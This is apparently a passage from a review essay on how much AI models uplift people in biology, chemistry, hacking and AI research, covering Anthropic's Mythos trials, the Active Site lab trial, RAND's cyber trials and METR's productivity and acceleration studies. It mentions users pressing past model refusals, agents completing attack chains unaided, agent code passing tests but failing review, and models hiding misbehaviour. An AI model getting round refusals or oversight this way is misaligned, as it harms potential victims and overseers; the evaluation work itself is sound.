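No participant succeeded end to end with either model. The average number of failures is still informative, because someone with four mistakes to fix is closer to a working protocol than someone with seven. But the groups were too small to show how much closer. With six people in one group and 12 in the other, researchers have an 80% chance of detecting a difference only if it is at least about 1.5 standard deviations. When a trial this small does find a significant effect, it tends to overestimate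 the size. An earlier group using Opus 4.5, an older model, averaged 5.6 critical failures, which was better than the group using Opus 4.6. The Opus 4.5 group had four days instead of three, but chance could also explain the gap.

In Anthropic's other trial of Mythos Preview, ten biologists with similar backgrounds used the model to write plans for a catastrophic biological attack. Outside experts graded the plans and judged that none was both highly uplifted and likely to succeed. Anthropic describes no control group, so the graders had to estimate the uplift themselves. Specialists using the same model wrote largely feasible plans, but Anthropic says such specialists can already do this without AI, so their success isn't evidence of uplift.

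Evidence on newer models relies even more on judgement, although Anthropic did include a control group in a chemistry trial of Claude Mythos 5, released in June 2026. Seven chemists had the model and three had only the internet, and Anthropic reports significant uplift. With only three chemists in the control group, one unusually weak or strong chemist could change that result a lot. In a biology trial, five teams each had a biologist, an operations expert and a skilled AI user. The teams reported moderate to high uplift on most steps, but every plan had critical gaps.

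The strongest warning sign from Mythos 5 came from a harmless exercise in protecting crops against an imaginary plant disease. Six biologists, three specialists in plant disease and three general microbiologists, each worked with an AI expert for 16 hours. Two of the three generalist teams beat all the specialist teams, which suggests that the model made up for their lack of specialist knowledge. Graders estimated that the work would have taken an average of 72.5 working days without AI. When Anthropic repeated the exercise for Mythos 5.1 with five biologists, the specialists did slightly better, though graders could not reliably tell specialist and generalist submissions apart. Because every team in both exercises had the model, the results are evidence about whether AI closes the gap between generalists and specialists, but they can't show how much more people can do with the model than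 with the internet alone.

Anthropic says it may skip uplift trials for models that don't advance the frontier, and it reports no group with only internet access in its biology tests of Mythos 5.1. MCNAIR's *Review of the CB Risk Determination in the Claude Mythos 5.1*, an outside assessment, finds that Anthropic's judgement of the risk depends mostly on weaknesses the model showed in red-teaming by experts and non-experts. Ratings from red-teaming can vary widely, as when two chemists rated Mythos 5.1 as comparable to a knowledgeable specialist and a third gave it zero, the mark for help no better than textbooks or a simple web search.

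Anthropic repeated its team exercises for Mythos 5.2 in November, and Mowshowitz (2026) quotes the results in *Fable and Mythos 5.2*. In one exercise, on viruses that infect bacteria, 13 of 16 participants said they could not have finished within 16 hours without the model. Graders estimated that reproducing the work without it would take 15 working days, up from 8.4 for work done with Opus 5.5. No report had yet scored above 3 out of 10 for feasibility. Mowshowitz agrees that Mythos 5.2 falls short of Anthropic's higher biology threshold, but he asks what score would have crossed it and doubts that this method will catch a sudden change in advance.

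A participant who says the task would have been impossible without AI is guessing, because nobody attempted it without AI. An internet-only group would show how well people do without it. Anthropic's reasoning for skipping trials makes sense for a model that is clearly weaker than one it has already tested, but less sense for a series of models that each improve a little, because the small gains can add up to a large one before anyone runs another controlled trial.

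### What a written answer leaves out

Anthropic stresses that a large gap remains between writing the virus protocol and carrying it out, because the procedure is difficult even for experts. Someone who only writes a plan doesn't have to obtain materials, handle them correctly or notice that a sample has gone bad.

A participant can also copy a good answer without understanding it. In the study by Zhang and colleagues, answers written with AI were about 38 words longer and contained more step-by-step lists, and many seemed to include text copied straight from a model. Protocols that Mythos Preview wrote alone were at least as good as the median protocol from people using it. A high mark on a written task may therefore reflect the model's ability and be weak evidence of what the person could do next.

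The mark scheme can distort the comparison. Mythos 5 scored 0.77 on one automated virology task, lower than Mythos Preview's 0.81. Anthropic attributes this to shorter answers that skipped small steps in the mark scheme, rather than to a loss of capability. The same effect could exaggerate uplift in a trial, because a chatbot makes it easy to write a long answer that mentions everything the graders are looking for.

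Mistakes are more serious in a laboratory than on a written test, because a confident error at the bench can waste weeks of work and scarce materials. When novices with AI said they were 100% confident, they averaged only about 45%, though the control group did worse at about 35%. But written tasks can also make people look less capable than they would be in practice, because someone at the bench may see that a step has failed, ask the model why and try again.

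## Uplift trials in the biology laboratory

Few researchers have compared people with and without AI on real laboratory work. Until 2026, published trials of this kind had at most ten participants. That year, Active Site, a non-profit that measures what AI can do in biology, published an eight-week trial with 153 participants. The people with AI got further with most of the work, but no more of them finished it than people without AI.

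### The Active Site trial

Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, recruited people around Boston who had no more than two weeks of hands-on experience in the laboratory techniques involved. Most were undergraduates and half were studying a biological science, so they probably learned faster than a typical member of the public would.

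The researchers randomly assigned 77 people to work with AI and the internet, and 76 to work with the internet alone. Everyone could attend up to 39 four-hour sessions (156 hours) between late June and late August 2025. The AI group could use the leading models from OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic, including o3, Gemini 2.5 and Claude Opus 4. The models' safety classifiers, which block dangerous requests, were off, so they didn't affect the result.

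The control group could search the web, watch videos and read forums, but could not ask anyone for help. The study's laptops and network blocked AI tools. The control group seems to have made little use of AI. Four members said they had occasionally used it to help with the study, and excluding them changed none of the conclusions.

The trial had five tasks. The first was a warm-up in measuring out tiny volumes of liquid. The three core tasks were keeping human cells alive and growing, assembling pieces of DNA (known as molecular cloning), and producing a virus. The fifth was measuring the amount of RNA in a sample. Together the tasks represent the work of making a virus from its genetic sequence. Participants received a goal for each task and a fully equipped laboratory, but no instructions, and no training apart from a safety course and four hours on how to use AI. They chose their own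 materials from a list that included irrelevant ones, and could attempt each task as often as they liked. To keep the trial safe, the researchers used a virus that does not cause disease and chose materials that did not carry over from one task to the next.

The people who judged the work did not know which group it came from. Two couriers collected samples under code names and mixed those of the two groups together before other staff tested them. The researchers had registered in advance that their main comparison would be the share of each group that completed all three core tasks. After the trial, but before learning who had used AI, they lowered the standard for virus production because limited supplies had made the original one unrealistic. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body for AI developers, helped fund the trial and had a representative on the board that authorised publication,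 though the funders had no authority over the design.

### Nine people finished

Four of the 77 people with AI (5.2%) completed all three core tasks, as did five of the 76 without it (6.6%). The P value was 0.759, which means a result at least this favourable to AI would occur about three times in four if AI made no difference.

A difference of one person is very weak evidence that AI lowered the success rate. If two more people in the AI group had finished, that group would have been ahead, at 7.8%. The 95% confidence interval for the ratio of success rates runs from 0.24 to 2.62, so AI could have cut the success rate by about three-quarters or multiplied it by more than two and a half.

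The researchers had planned for many more participants to succeed. Their pilot work suggested success rates of 18.8% without AI and 40.4% with it, and about 150 participants would have been enough to detect a gap that large. At the control group's actual success rate, the trial had only a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds (a rise from 6.6% to about 12%) and a 73% chance of detecting a tripling (a rise to about 17%).

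The trial is still good evidence against a large jump in end-to-end success among novices using mid-2025 models. The interval for the effect of AI runs from 9.9 percentage points worse to 6.9 better. It excludes the 22-point gain in the researchers' plan and the 15-point gain that outside forecasters had predicted, but not a doubling of the success rate.

More people completed the single tasks, so some of those results are more precise. Active Site's *Does frontier AI enhance novices in molecular biology?* gives the success rates, and Hong and colleagues give the ratios between them:

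| Task | With AI | Internet only | Ratio (95% confidence interval) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Measuring liquids (warm-up) | 82% | 78% | 1.05 (0.89 to 1.25) |
| Cell culture (core) | 69% | 55% | 1.25 (0.97 to 1.62) |
| Molecular cloning (core) | 16% | 18% | 0.85 (0.42 to 1.69) |
| Virus production (core) | 18% | 12% | 1.54 (0.72 to 3.29) |
| RNA measurement | 10% | 7% | 1.58 (0.57 to 4.43) |
| All three core tasks | 5.2% | 6.6% | 0.79 (0.24 to 2.62) |

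The AI group did better on four of the five tasks, but none of the differences was statistically significant. Cell culture came closest, with a P value of 0.059. Among the 128 people who attended at least 35 sessions, 80% of those with AI and 62.5% of those without it succeeded at cell culture, and the P value fell to 0.025. The evidence for a real effect is modest because the researchers compared success on four tasks without adjusting for the number of comparisons. Four independent tests have about a 19% chance of producing at least one P value below 0.05 when AI has no effect.

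The AI group did better on most tasks, but fewer of its members completed all three core tasks. Fourteen people with AI produced the virus, compared with nine without it. Only four of the 14 also completed the other two core tasks, compared with five of the nine. Participants had to succeed at cell culture before they could start on the virus, so most of the 14 did not complete cloning.

### Progress short of finishing

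Because so few people finished, the researchers also combined all five tasks in one statistical model. The model uses the results on each task to inform the estimates for the others, and it allows for differences in ability between people. For a typical task of this kind, it estimated a 1.42-fold increase in success with AI. The 95% credible interval is 0.74 to 2.62, meaning there is a 95% probability that the true value lies in that range if the model's assumptions hold. The probability that AI helped at all was about 86%.

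For the three core tasks together, the same statistical model estimated a 1.32-fold increase (0.69 to 2.35), although fewer people finished all three with AI than without it. The estimate is higher than the raw result because it gives weight to the AI group's better performance on individual tasks. That is reasonable if AI helps about equally with most laboratory work, but less convincing if the AI models of 2025 were unusually bad at cloning, because one weak step is enough to stop the whole project.

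The AI group also got further before failing. Hong and colleagues divided the four main tasks into 22 steps, and the AI group had a higher completion rate on all but one, the last step of cloning. This is weaker evidence than 21 independent results would be, because a group in which more people start a task will tend to stay ahead on the later steps too. When the researchers instead analysed the furthest step each person reached, they estimated an 81% to 96% probability that AI helped, depending on the task.

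People with AI also succeeded at cell culture about six days sooner on average, counting those who never succeeded as taking until the end of the study. They typically needed three attempts instead of four. The eight-week trial was too short to show whether someone with more time would turn the time saved into a finished product.

People with access to AI had about 1.8 times the odds of succeeding at cell culture as people without it. A moderate difference in ability made about as much difference, since people who scored one standard deviation higher on a test of non-verbal reasoning had 1.9 times the odds of success. Participants with AI sent an average of 23 prompts a day, but those who exchanged more text with the models were not significantly more successful. Forty percent never uploaded a picture, which might have helped a model diagnose a problem, though people who uploaded more pictures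 did no better. Over the eight weeks, people with AI became less convinced that it was helping, while people without it became more convinced that it would have helped.

The trial was easier than a real attempt in some ways and harder in others. Participants had a stocked laboratory and did the tasks separately instead of joining them into one project. Active Site notes that the virus they made is generally simpler to produce than influenza. But participants could not ask other people for help or study at home, and they had to stop after eight weeks. Luca Righetti, one of the trial's senior authors, writes in an essay for METR (2026) that nobody yet knows whether such trials overestimate or underestimate the real effect. He stresses that this trial directly covered only one kind of threat, a novice who needs help with hands-on work.

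Righetti values the trial partly because it established how well novices do without AI, which had been a major point of disagreement. If a future trial found an uplift of 15 percentage points, researchers could now compare it with the 6.6% baseline and see that it would more than triple that rate.

### Ten people at Los Alamos

An earlier pilot at Los Alamos National Laboratory in the United States, reported in *Measuring skill-based uplift from AI in a real biological laboratory*, had promising but very uncertain results. Ten employees who had never worked in a biology laboratory tried to make bacteria produce a harmless protein, a task that takes about three days. All ten had the internet, and five also had OpenAI's o1 model. Three people with AI and one without it finished on their first attempt. After a second attempt, the totals rose to four with AI and three without. Tests then confirmed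 the protein in samples from three people with AI and two without.

Chance alone would produce a first-attempt gap at least this large about a quarter of the time. Experts also helped participants who got stuck, so the success rates do not show what either group could have done without that help.

The researchers learned more from watching people work. In early sessions they used a version of ChatGPT that could see and talk, and it often told people to press a red button on equipment that had none. The o1 model seemed to solve this problem, but its long answers slowed people down. The researchers conclude that uplift studies should aim for a detailed record of how people use AI. Such records are valuable, and they later explained much of what happened in the Active Site trial. The researchers go too far, however, in concluding that formal tests of statistical significance make little sense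 for uplift studies, because anyone deciding whether to release a model needs to know whether an apparent effect is just luck.

### Bad advice or unskilled hands

Some people took the Active Site result as confirmation that AI cannot replace practice at the bench. Others thought the models of 2025 were not good enough. Rodriguez, Mak and Admans (2026) looked for the explanation in the participants' laboratory notebooks and conversations with the models. Their analysis, *Why didn’t LLMs uplift novices in the lab?*, was a joint project of SecureBio, a biosecurity organisation, and RAND.

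The first task was cloning, which involves planning on a computer before any work by hand. Participants had to decide which pieces of DNA to use and how to join them. In the original data, 60 people in the AI group requested materials and 56 requested the correct ones. Only 12 of those 56 (21%) went on to make the right product, which makes hands-on work look like the main obstacle.

The original coding was too generous, however, because it counted a request as correct if it included the right pieces, even if the person had also asked for several wrong ones. According to the notebooks, 27 of the 60 people used the wrong pieces in their last attempt, and another four used the right pieces with the wrong method. Only 29 had a plan that could have worked, and 12 of them (41%) succeeded.

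The recoding changes the classification of the failures even more. Of the 60 people who requested materials, 48 failed. In the original data, four of them had failed at planning and 44 at the bench. After the recoding, 31 of the 48, about two-thirds, had a plan that could not have worked however good their manual skills were, and 17 had a sound plan but failed anyway.

If all 60 had started with a sound plan and 41% of them had succeeded, about 25 people in the AI group (32%) would have completed the task, compared with the 16% who actually did and 18% of the control group. The true figure would probably be lower. Rodriguez and colleagues acknowledge that people with bad plans might have failed at the lab work even with good ones, and that people who plan well may also do lab work more carefully. The recoding also uses only each person's last attempt, so someone who failed with a sound plan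 and then switched to a bad one counts as a planning failure.

The conversations contained a lot of wrong advice, but novices can also misunderstand good advice, so the model did not cause every bad plan. Hong and colleagues had also found that the models often suggested incorrect DNA sequences and materials, and AISI's tests had found a similar weakness in the models' DNA designs. Measuring how much damage the advice did would require the same recoding for the control group, because people who rely on the internet make planning mistakes too.

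These errors also help explain why benchmarks were a poor guide to the result. In early 2025, o3 had outscored 94% of expert virologists on troubleshooting questions in their own specialities, as Righetti notes in the METR essay. That score did not predict the trouble with planning the cloning, and a benchmark for that step alone would probably have predicted the trial's result better.

Rodriguez and colleagues found that models from 2026 no longer make several of the mistakes that mattered most in the trial. The newer models also handle poorly written questions much better, which matters because novices often don't know what to ask. The result from mid-2025 is therefore weak evidence about the models available at the end of 2026, and a new trial could well find more uplift. But 17 of the 29 people with a sound plan still failed. Better plans would give more people a chance of success at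 the bench, but only a new trial can show how many would succeed.

### Skill learned only by doing

Tacit knowledge is skill that people usually learn through practice and find hard to put into words. If making biological weapons requires a lot of it, even perfect written advice from a chatbot may not help a novice much.

Olvera, in *Tacit Knowledge*, an essay for the Golden Gate Institute for AI, argues that the barrier is real. Published instructions for most of the relevant techniques have existed for decades, but biologists learn to carry them out through years of failure under a mentor. A protocol may call for handling a sample gently, for example, but how gently depends on the material, the equipment and how long the sample has been standing. Beginners have particular trouble with contamination. A stray bacterium can multiply and take over a culture, and someone working alone may need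 weeks to find out why the work keeps failing. Olvera's main historical example is Aum Shinrikyo, a Japanese cult with about $1 billion and a team of specialists, which sprayed what it believed was anthrax from a rooftop without harming anyone.

Jia, Bostock and Mak (2026), in *The Myth of the “Tacit Knowledge” Barrier*, object that the term “tacit knowledge” covers skills of very different difficulty. They estimate that a beginner can learn basic manual techniques in days with supervision and in weeks without it. They also estimate that learning to carry out a whole protocol or recognise common problems takes weeks to months, learning to adapt a protocol to new conditions takes months to years, and learning to diagnose an undocumented failure takes years. They argue that the simplest route to biological misuse requires only foundational skills, so biosecurity experts should not rely on inexperience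 to stop attackers. Mak also worked on the reanalysis of the Active Site trial.

Jia and colleagues argue that ordinary people can learn these skills, citing the about 131,500 degrees in biological and biomedical sciences that US universities awarded in 2022 and the 7,500 students who enter a competition to engineer organisms each year. But most of those students had teachers and well-run laboratories, so their success is much weaker evidence about how quickly someone could learn alone.

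The Active Site trial is a better test, because nobody taught the participants how to do the tasks. About four in five learned to measure liquids to the required standard. More than half of the control group succeeded at cell culture, which people traditionally learn from a mentor. Both results support Jia and colleagues. Only 12% of the control group succeeded at producing the virus, but lack of time may explain part of that, because half of the group had still not succeeded at cell culture after six weeks and had little or no time left for the virus.

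Participants in both groups named YouTube as their most helpful resource, ahead of any single AI model. Hong and colleagues suggest that demonstrations teach tacit skills, such as judging the health of cells by eye, better than written conversation does. If so, part of the barrier comes from how people communicate with AI, and it could shrink as models get better at using video.

Brent and McKelvey (2025) argue in *Contemporary Foundation AI Models Increase Biological Weapons Risk* that safety assessments relying on tacit knowledge create a false sense of security. One of their examples is a Norwegian ultranationalist who carried out complex chemical syntheses and built a bomb. They identify what such projects need to succeed and argue that language models can describe it in words.

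Explosives are an imperfect guide to biology because, as Olvera points out, a trace of contamination that a chemist could ignore can grow until it ruins a biologist's work. Single cases are also weak evidence for either side, because writers choose them knowing how they ended. A reader who had worked with DNA commented on Olvera's essay that Aum Shinrikyo was freakishly incompetent, and that basic hand-eye coordination is enough for the vast majority of materials.

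The main disagreement is over whether a dangerous project would need expert judgement or only routine skills. The trial cannot settle this, because its participants made a harmless virus that is relatively easy to produce. The reanalysis weakens one argument for the barrier, since many failures that looked like a lack of manual skill were failures of planning. Olvera accepts that automated laboratories guided by AI could eventually replace much of the skill that people now learn by hand, and warns that tests of textbook knowledge would not detect this.

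### No laboratory trials with experts

Trained biologists already have much of this skill, so AI might help them in quite different ways. A literature review from May 2026 found no published laboratory trial that compared experts with and without AI, and none appears to have come out since. The nearest evidence comes from written tasks, such as Anthropic's virus-protocol trial of Claude Mythos Preview, in which nobody carried out the protocols.

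Experts could gain more or less from AI than novices. Hong and colleagues note that experts can recognise wrong answers and ask better follow-up questions. A trained biologist might have caught many of the planning mistakes that caused novices to fail the cloning task. But they could also have planned the task without AI, which leaves less room for improvement. Experts would probably benefit most on work at the limits of their knowledge, which is also the hardest to test.

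In the METR essay, Righetti gives several reasons for the gap. Teams of experts are harder to recruit than novices. Success is also harder to define for new research than for an established procedure, where a laboratory test can show whether the product is right. And research that could help an attacker needs closer oversight. He thinks researchers can overcome these problems, but only after several rounds of trial and error, so he wants them to start piloting studies of experts now.

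## Uplift trials in hacking and programming

Hacking trials can simulate real harm more closely than biology trials can, because participants can carry out a whole attack on a practice computer without endangering anyone. RAND ran a hacking trial for AISI between September 2025 and January 2026, and Aguirre, van Soest and colleagues published the results in May 2026 in *Investigating the potential use of frontier AI models for offensive cyberattacks*.

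### Attacks from start to finish

The 157 participants ranged from novices to technical people, some of whom had a background in cybersecurity. Half were randomly assigned to work with AI and the rest to work without it. The available models included OpenAI's o3 and GPT-5, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.1 and Claude Sonnet 3.7, and Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro. Everyone had eight hours to attempt three attack chains, each a series of steps making up a complete attack. The chains covered network operations, exploiting operating systems, and finding and exploiting flaws in software. Participants with AI used the models as chatbots, so they directed the attack throughout instead of handing it to an autonomous agent.

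Few differences in completion rates were statistically significant at any skill level. Almost everyone failed the harder chains, with or without AI, so those chains provide little evidence about uplift.

On the easiest chain, the completion rate with AI was 18 percentage points higher among novices and five points higher among technical participants. An 18-point gain would matter if it were real, but the trial was too small to establish that. If there were 40 novices in each group and about half of them finished, the 95% confidence interval would extend about 22 points either side of the estimate. The 13-point difference between the two gains is even less certain, because it combines the errors in both estimates.

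AI helped novices most with the first questions in each chain. Aguirre and colleagues call this "onboarding" uplift. They think the models gave novices a mix of basic skills and motivation to keep going, but didn't improve their work on later steps much. If they are right, AI could increase the number of people who seriously attempt an attack, a number that uplift trials don't measure.

Novices who finished a challenge did so 2.2 times faster with AI than without it, and technical participants did so 1.4 times faster. Neither result was statistically significant. The comparison covers only people who finished, so it loses some of the benefit of random assignment. For example, if AI enabled some weaker novices to finish, but slowly, their times would raise the AI group's average.

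Half of the people in the AI group had a model refuse a request, and 40% of those (about one in five of the group) needed three or more follow-ups. RAND left the safeguards on, so the trial may understate how much the models could help someone who bypassed them.

### The same challenges with an agent

RAND's result was out of date before RAND published it. A follow-up, *AI agents put offensive cyber within reach of novices* (Sperisen, Aguirre and colleagues, June 2026), gave the same challenges to Claude Code, an Anthropic tool that lets a model run commands and work through a task by itself. Using Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 4.6, which were available in April, Claude Code solved every challenge in under an hour, at a total cost of under $20. The researchers included no meaningful knowledge of hacking in their instructions and stepped in only when a process got stuck.

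The retest had no novices and no control group, so it was not an uplift trial. But the first trial had shown that hardly anyone could complete the harder chains, even with a chatbot. The person in the retest contributed so little that a novice who could install the tool would probably have done about as well. The retest is therefore strong evidence that an unskilled person can now do much more on these challenges. It doesn't separate the effect of better models from the effect of using them as agents, since both changed at once.

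Sperisen and colleagues also suggest that unskilled novices can probably exploit many unpatched systems now, or will be able to very soon. The evidence for this is weaker because the challenges were "capture the flag" exercises, in which designers build a vulnerable system that has a solution, and nobody was defending it. In at least one run, a model also used progress that a different model had left on the target, which made that run easier than starting afresh. Sperisen and colleagues want future tests to include active defenders, and note that tests of attack alone leave out any help AI gives defenders.

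### Why faster AI research counts as a danger

AI companies also use AI to write code, run experiments and analyse results for their next models. This shortens the time available to respond to any other warning, though it isn't harmful in itself. Suppose a model reaches a worrying score and, at the present pace of research, a model capable of serious harm would arrive a year later. If research then goes twice as fast, the harmful model will arrive in six months, before a safeguard that takes nine months to build is ready.

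This matters less if the safeguards speed up too. In *Measuring AI R&D Automation*, Chan, Padarath and colleagues (2026) give reasons why they might not. Safety is harder to measure than capability, especially if a model hides its misbehaviour, so automated researchers may make slower progress on safety. Governments and other institutions already take years to understand and respond to a new technology, and AI research tools won't necessarily make them faster. There may also be a feedback loop, in which better models produce better research, which produces better models.

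Automation can also reduce the danger. Forecasting tools might predict attacks, AI reviewers might catch errors that people miss, and researchers who no longer write code could spend the time supervising. So faster research alone doesn't show that the danger has grown. Chan and colleagues recommend that companies track whether AI speeds up safety research as much as other research. They say one way to do this is to run trials that compare people with and without AI, though staff surveys are much less work.

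### METR's trials with programmers

A trial METR ran in the first half of 2025 gives reason to distrust those surveys. Sixteen experienced developers from major open-source projects picked tasks from their own to-do lists, breaking large jobs into pieces of an hour or two. They estimated how long each task would take with and without AI. METR then randomly decided whether the developer could use AI on each of the 246 tasks, so every developer worked both with and without it.

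METR found that 16 developers working on projects they already knew well took 19% longer to complete tasks when they could use AI, although they had expected it to make them faster and believed it had. The sample is narrow, and METR describes the result as a snapshot of early 2025. It is now a poor guide to how much AI helps programmers, but people may still misjudge how much AI helps them.

METR also gave a small set of the same tasks to an AI agent working alone. The agent's code often passed all the automated tests but very rarely passed a manual review. Benchmarks that rely on automated tests would have counted much of that work as successful.

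In August 2025 METR started another experiment, with more developers and newer tools. Developers returning from the original trial were about 18% faster with AI and new recruits about 4% faster, but both estimates were very uncertain. METR (2026) considers the data unreliable, mainly because many more developers now refused to take part if they had to do some tasks without AI. Those who refused were probably the ones AI helped most, so the experiment probably underestimates the speedup. According to METR's announcement, quoted on the blog Birchtree, AI was likely speeding developers up more in early 2026 than a year before, but the data were "only very weak evidence" of how much more. Uplift trials on harmful tasks could have the same problem as fewer people are willing to work without AI.

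Between February and April 2026, METR then surveyed 349 technical workers about how much faster AI made their tasks and how much more valuable it made their work to them, their team or their managers. The median estimates were 3 times for speed and 1.4 to 2 times for value, depending on the question. Speed can exaggerate the benefit because people start doing extra tasks, such as building minor tools, that AI makes quick but that weren't worth doing before (METR, 2026).

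Both medians come from people's own estimates. METR (2026) reviewed the risk report that Anthropic published in February and concluded that the company's staff survey gave little evidence about the level of risk. The sample was small, the questions were coarse, and METR's earlier research had shown that it is hard to get well-calibrated answers to such surveys.

### Anthropic's rate of progress

Anthropic's figures for how much AI speeds up its own work depend heavily on what it counts. In the second quarter of 2026, its staff merged eight times as much code per day as in 2021 to 2024. According to The Decoder, Anthropic says this almost certainly overstates the real productivity gain. In a March survey, the median estimate among 130 employees was that Claude Mythos Preview had increased their output fourfold, but Anthropic thinks the true number is somewhat lower.

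Thomas Kwa of METR used several standard economic models to estimate how eight times as much code would affect research (Kwa, 2026). Under every model, coding agents alone had more than doubled a researcher's effective output. Kwa stresses that this is his own opinion and that some colleagues disagree. His calculation assumes that the new code is as good and as concise as the old, which is doubtful because Anthropic has said that in late 2025 code written by Claude was somewhat worse than its human-written code.

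METR later examined Anthropic's internal data and interviewed about 15 employees. The work took the equivalent of about two and a half full-time staff 11 weeks, from August to October 2026. METR concluded that Anthropic was improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025. METR would not have been surprised if the true multiple were as low as 1.3 or as high as 3. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) gives the main figures.

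The published part of the case rests on a capability score, Anthropic's internal version of the Epoch Capabilities Index. Scores since October 2025 have risen 1.9 times as fast as before (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8). The estimate had been about 1.7 without the most recent unreleased models, according to Mowshowitz (2026) in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (RSI is recursive self-improvement). He notes that someone looking only at public models could argue that there was a single jump with Claude Mythos Preview and no lasting change of pace.

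Other reasonable ways of analysing the scores gave results from 1.1 to 2.9. When METR included models from other developers, the estimate fell to 1.4. METR suggests that Anthropic's models may be less tuned to benchmarks than its competitors' models, or that Anthropic's earlier scores may have been too low, in which case some of the apparent acceleration is an error. The benchmarks are also increasingly saturated.

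To show that AI caused the acceleration, METR would ideally have compared Anthropic with an identical company that did not use AI. No such company exists, so METR had to rule out other explanations. It was confident that faster growth in training compute, the computing power used to train models, was not the reason. It guessed that AI was responsible for about 80% of the current acceleration, but thought other factors had probably contributed when progress first sped up in late 2025. The 80% figure is much less certain than the acceleration itself.

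Outsiders can't check much of this. Anthropic could remove any non-public information, and METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) states that the company redacted "a majority of the evidence we found most informative". Anthropic said the redacted information, which included estimates of progress in algorithms and details of possible bottlenecks, could help other developers move faster. Anthropic also dropped a planned check of how it divided its computing power between safety and capabilities, the part of the assessment most relevant to whether safeguards are keeping up. METR took no payment but used Anthropic's models for free, and one team member declined a job offer from the company before or during the work.

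The redactions make the public evidence weaker than METR's conclusion, but they are not a good reason to dismiss that conclusion, because METR saw the missing material and still settled on a figure close to the published one. *Anthropic is rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls* (Chan and Huamani, 2026) also reports that METR thought Anthropic's public risk report from August had understated the acceleration. METR found no bottleneck that would prevent further acceleration. AI could not yet contribute very significantly to the most important parts of training without human help, but Anthropic's researchers described early signs that it might do so soon.

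### How much faster the researchers must be

A doubling of overall progress implies a much larger gain for each researcher, as Cotra (2026) argues in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*. Cotra did not work on the assessment herself. Her argument has three steps:

1. Capability depends on both training compute and the efficiency of the methods that use it. Suppose each contributed half of past progress. If compute keeps growing at its old rate, methods must improve three times as fast for overall progress to double. Cotra uses a range of two to three times.
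2. Discovering better methods takes both researchers' labour and computing power for experiments. In a simple model where these matter equally, multiplying labour by four only doubles the rate of discovery. A rate two to three times as high therefore needs four to nine times as much labour.
3. Faster research uses up the easy discoveries sooner, so researchers need still more help to maintain the new pace. Cotra's rough estimate is a tenfold gain in labour.

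A tenfold gain here means each researcher works as if they had ten days for every day that passes, which is more useful than hiring nine assistants who need instructions. Cotra notes that Anthropic staff informally report a gain of about 12 times. This agreement only weakly supports the estimate, because people have judged such gains poorly before. The estimate also depends on the assumption in the second step, since a smaller gain would be enough to double progress if labour matters more than experiments.

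Cotra warns that the gains could compound, because faster progress produces better models to do the research. That would be more alarming than a single doubling, because each new warning would leave less time than the last. Anthropic's threshold for dramatic acceleration is a doubling plausibly due to AI, and Cotra thinks the company had already crossed it. But METR's figure covers only tasks with clear answers, so progress on real attacks, or on research that depends on judgement, may be slower.

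### From code to finished software

*Writing Code vs. Shipping Code* (Demirer, Musolff and Yang, 2026), a much larger study of ordinary programmers, measured how far such gains extend. It combined public records from more than 100,000 developers on GitHub, a site for storing and sharing code, with Microsoft's data on their use of AI tools. The data run from 2022 to 2026 and cover tools that complete a line as the developer types, agents that work alongside the developer, and agents that work unattended.

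After developers had adopted all of these tools, their output at each stage was, on average, this many times what it would otherwise have been:

| Stage | Output with AI, as a multiple of output without it |
|---|---|
| Lines of code | 17.3 |
| Files changed | 3.9 |
| Commits (saved sets of changes) | 2.8 |
| Pull requests (changes submitted for review) | 2.5 |
| Projects worked on | 1.5 |
| Releases (versions issued for use) | 1.3 |

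Commits rose by 180%, but releases rose by only 30%. Older tools that only completed lines had also raised commits more than releases, by about 40% compared with 10%.

Developers chose when to adopt AI rather than being randomly assigned to it, and some may have adopted it just as they started a busy project. Demirer and colleagues matched each adopter with a developer who had been similarly active in the same week one year earlier, which avoided comparing adopters with people whose AI use was undetected. They checked that the two groups had been following similar trends, and that the method did not find the same effects for programming tools without AI. They could also compare their estimate for line completion with an earlier field experiment on the same tool. These checks make a large bias less likely but can't exclude one.

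Demirer and colleagues explain the pattern by the work that people still do. Someone has to review the new code, combine it with the rest and decide when it is ready. They estimate an elasticity of substitution of 0.25 between the output of one stage and human effort at the next, which means that extra code is a poor replacement for extra human work. In a simplified version of their model that gives both inputs equal weight, output is

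Y = (½X⁻³ + ½H⁻³)^(−1/3)

where X is the code arriving from the previous stage, H is human effort, and both start at 1. Doubling the code raises output by only 21%. Even an unlimited amount of code would raise it by no more than 26% unless people also did more work or AI took over some of theirs.

The gains shrank further once software reached the public. Since mid-2025, the number of new apps has risen in three of the four large marketplaces the researchers studied and changed little in the fourth. But total use of new apps in their first three months did not rise in any of them, and a growing share of new apps did not attract even a modest audience. Many of the extra apps may be poor, or users may need more time to find the good ones. The number of releases also doesn't measure their size or quality, so the 30% figure could understate the gain if each release now contains more. The data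 exclude most software that companies write for their own use.

Anthropic's figures follow a similar pattern. Code increased eightfold while the rate of progress on benchmarks roughly doubled, although the two figures cover different periods. In the RAND trial, AI helped novices most at the start of an attack and made little clear difference to whether they finished. In all of these cases, measuring only the early steps would have overestimated the change in finished results.

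The gap can close suddenly, however. Suppose an unaided novice has a 50% chance of completing each of the first three steps of an attack and a 10% chance of completing the fourth and last, so the whole attack works about 1% of the time. If AI raises each of the first three chances to 90%, the attack still works only 7% of the time. If a later model raises the last chance to 90% as well, the success rate jumps to 66%. Something like this may have happened between RAND's trial and its retest, when an agent completed chains that nearly everyone had failed to complete a few months earlier.

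Attackers may also face fewer bottlenecks than software companies do. A criminal doesn't need colleagues to approve the code or customers to like it, and can often tolerate a program that fails on most targets. The fall from 180% to 30% is therefore an uncertain guide to how much successful attacks would increase if attackers could write code faster. AI companies could remove one of their bottlenecks by letting models merge unreviewed code, which would speed up research but also remove a check on what the models are doing.

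## Red-team success rates and behaviour in staged tests

Some participants in RAND's hacking trial had requests refused, but the trial did not measure how easily a determined person could get past those refusals. Red-teamers measure this directly by asking for help that the model should refuse and counting how often they get it.

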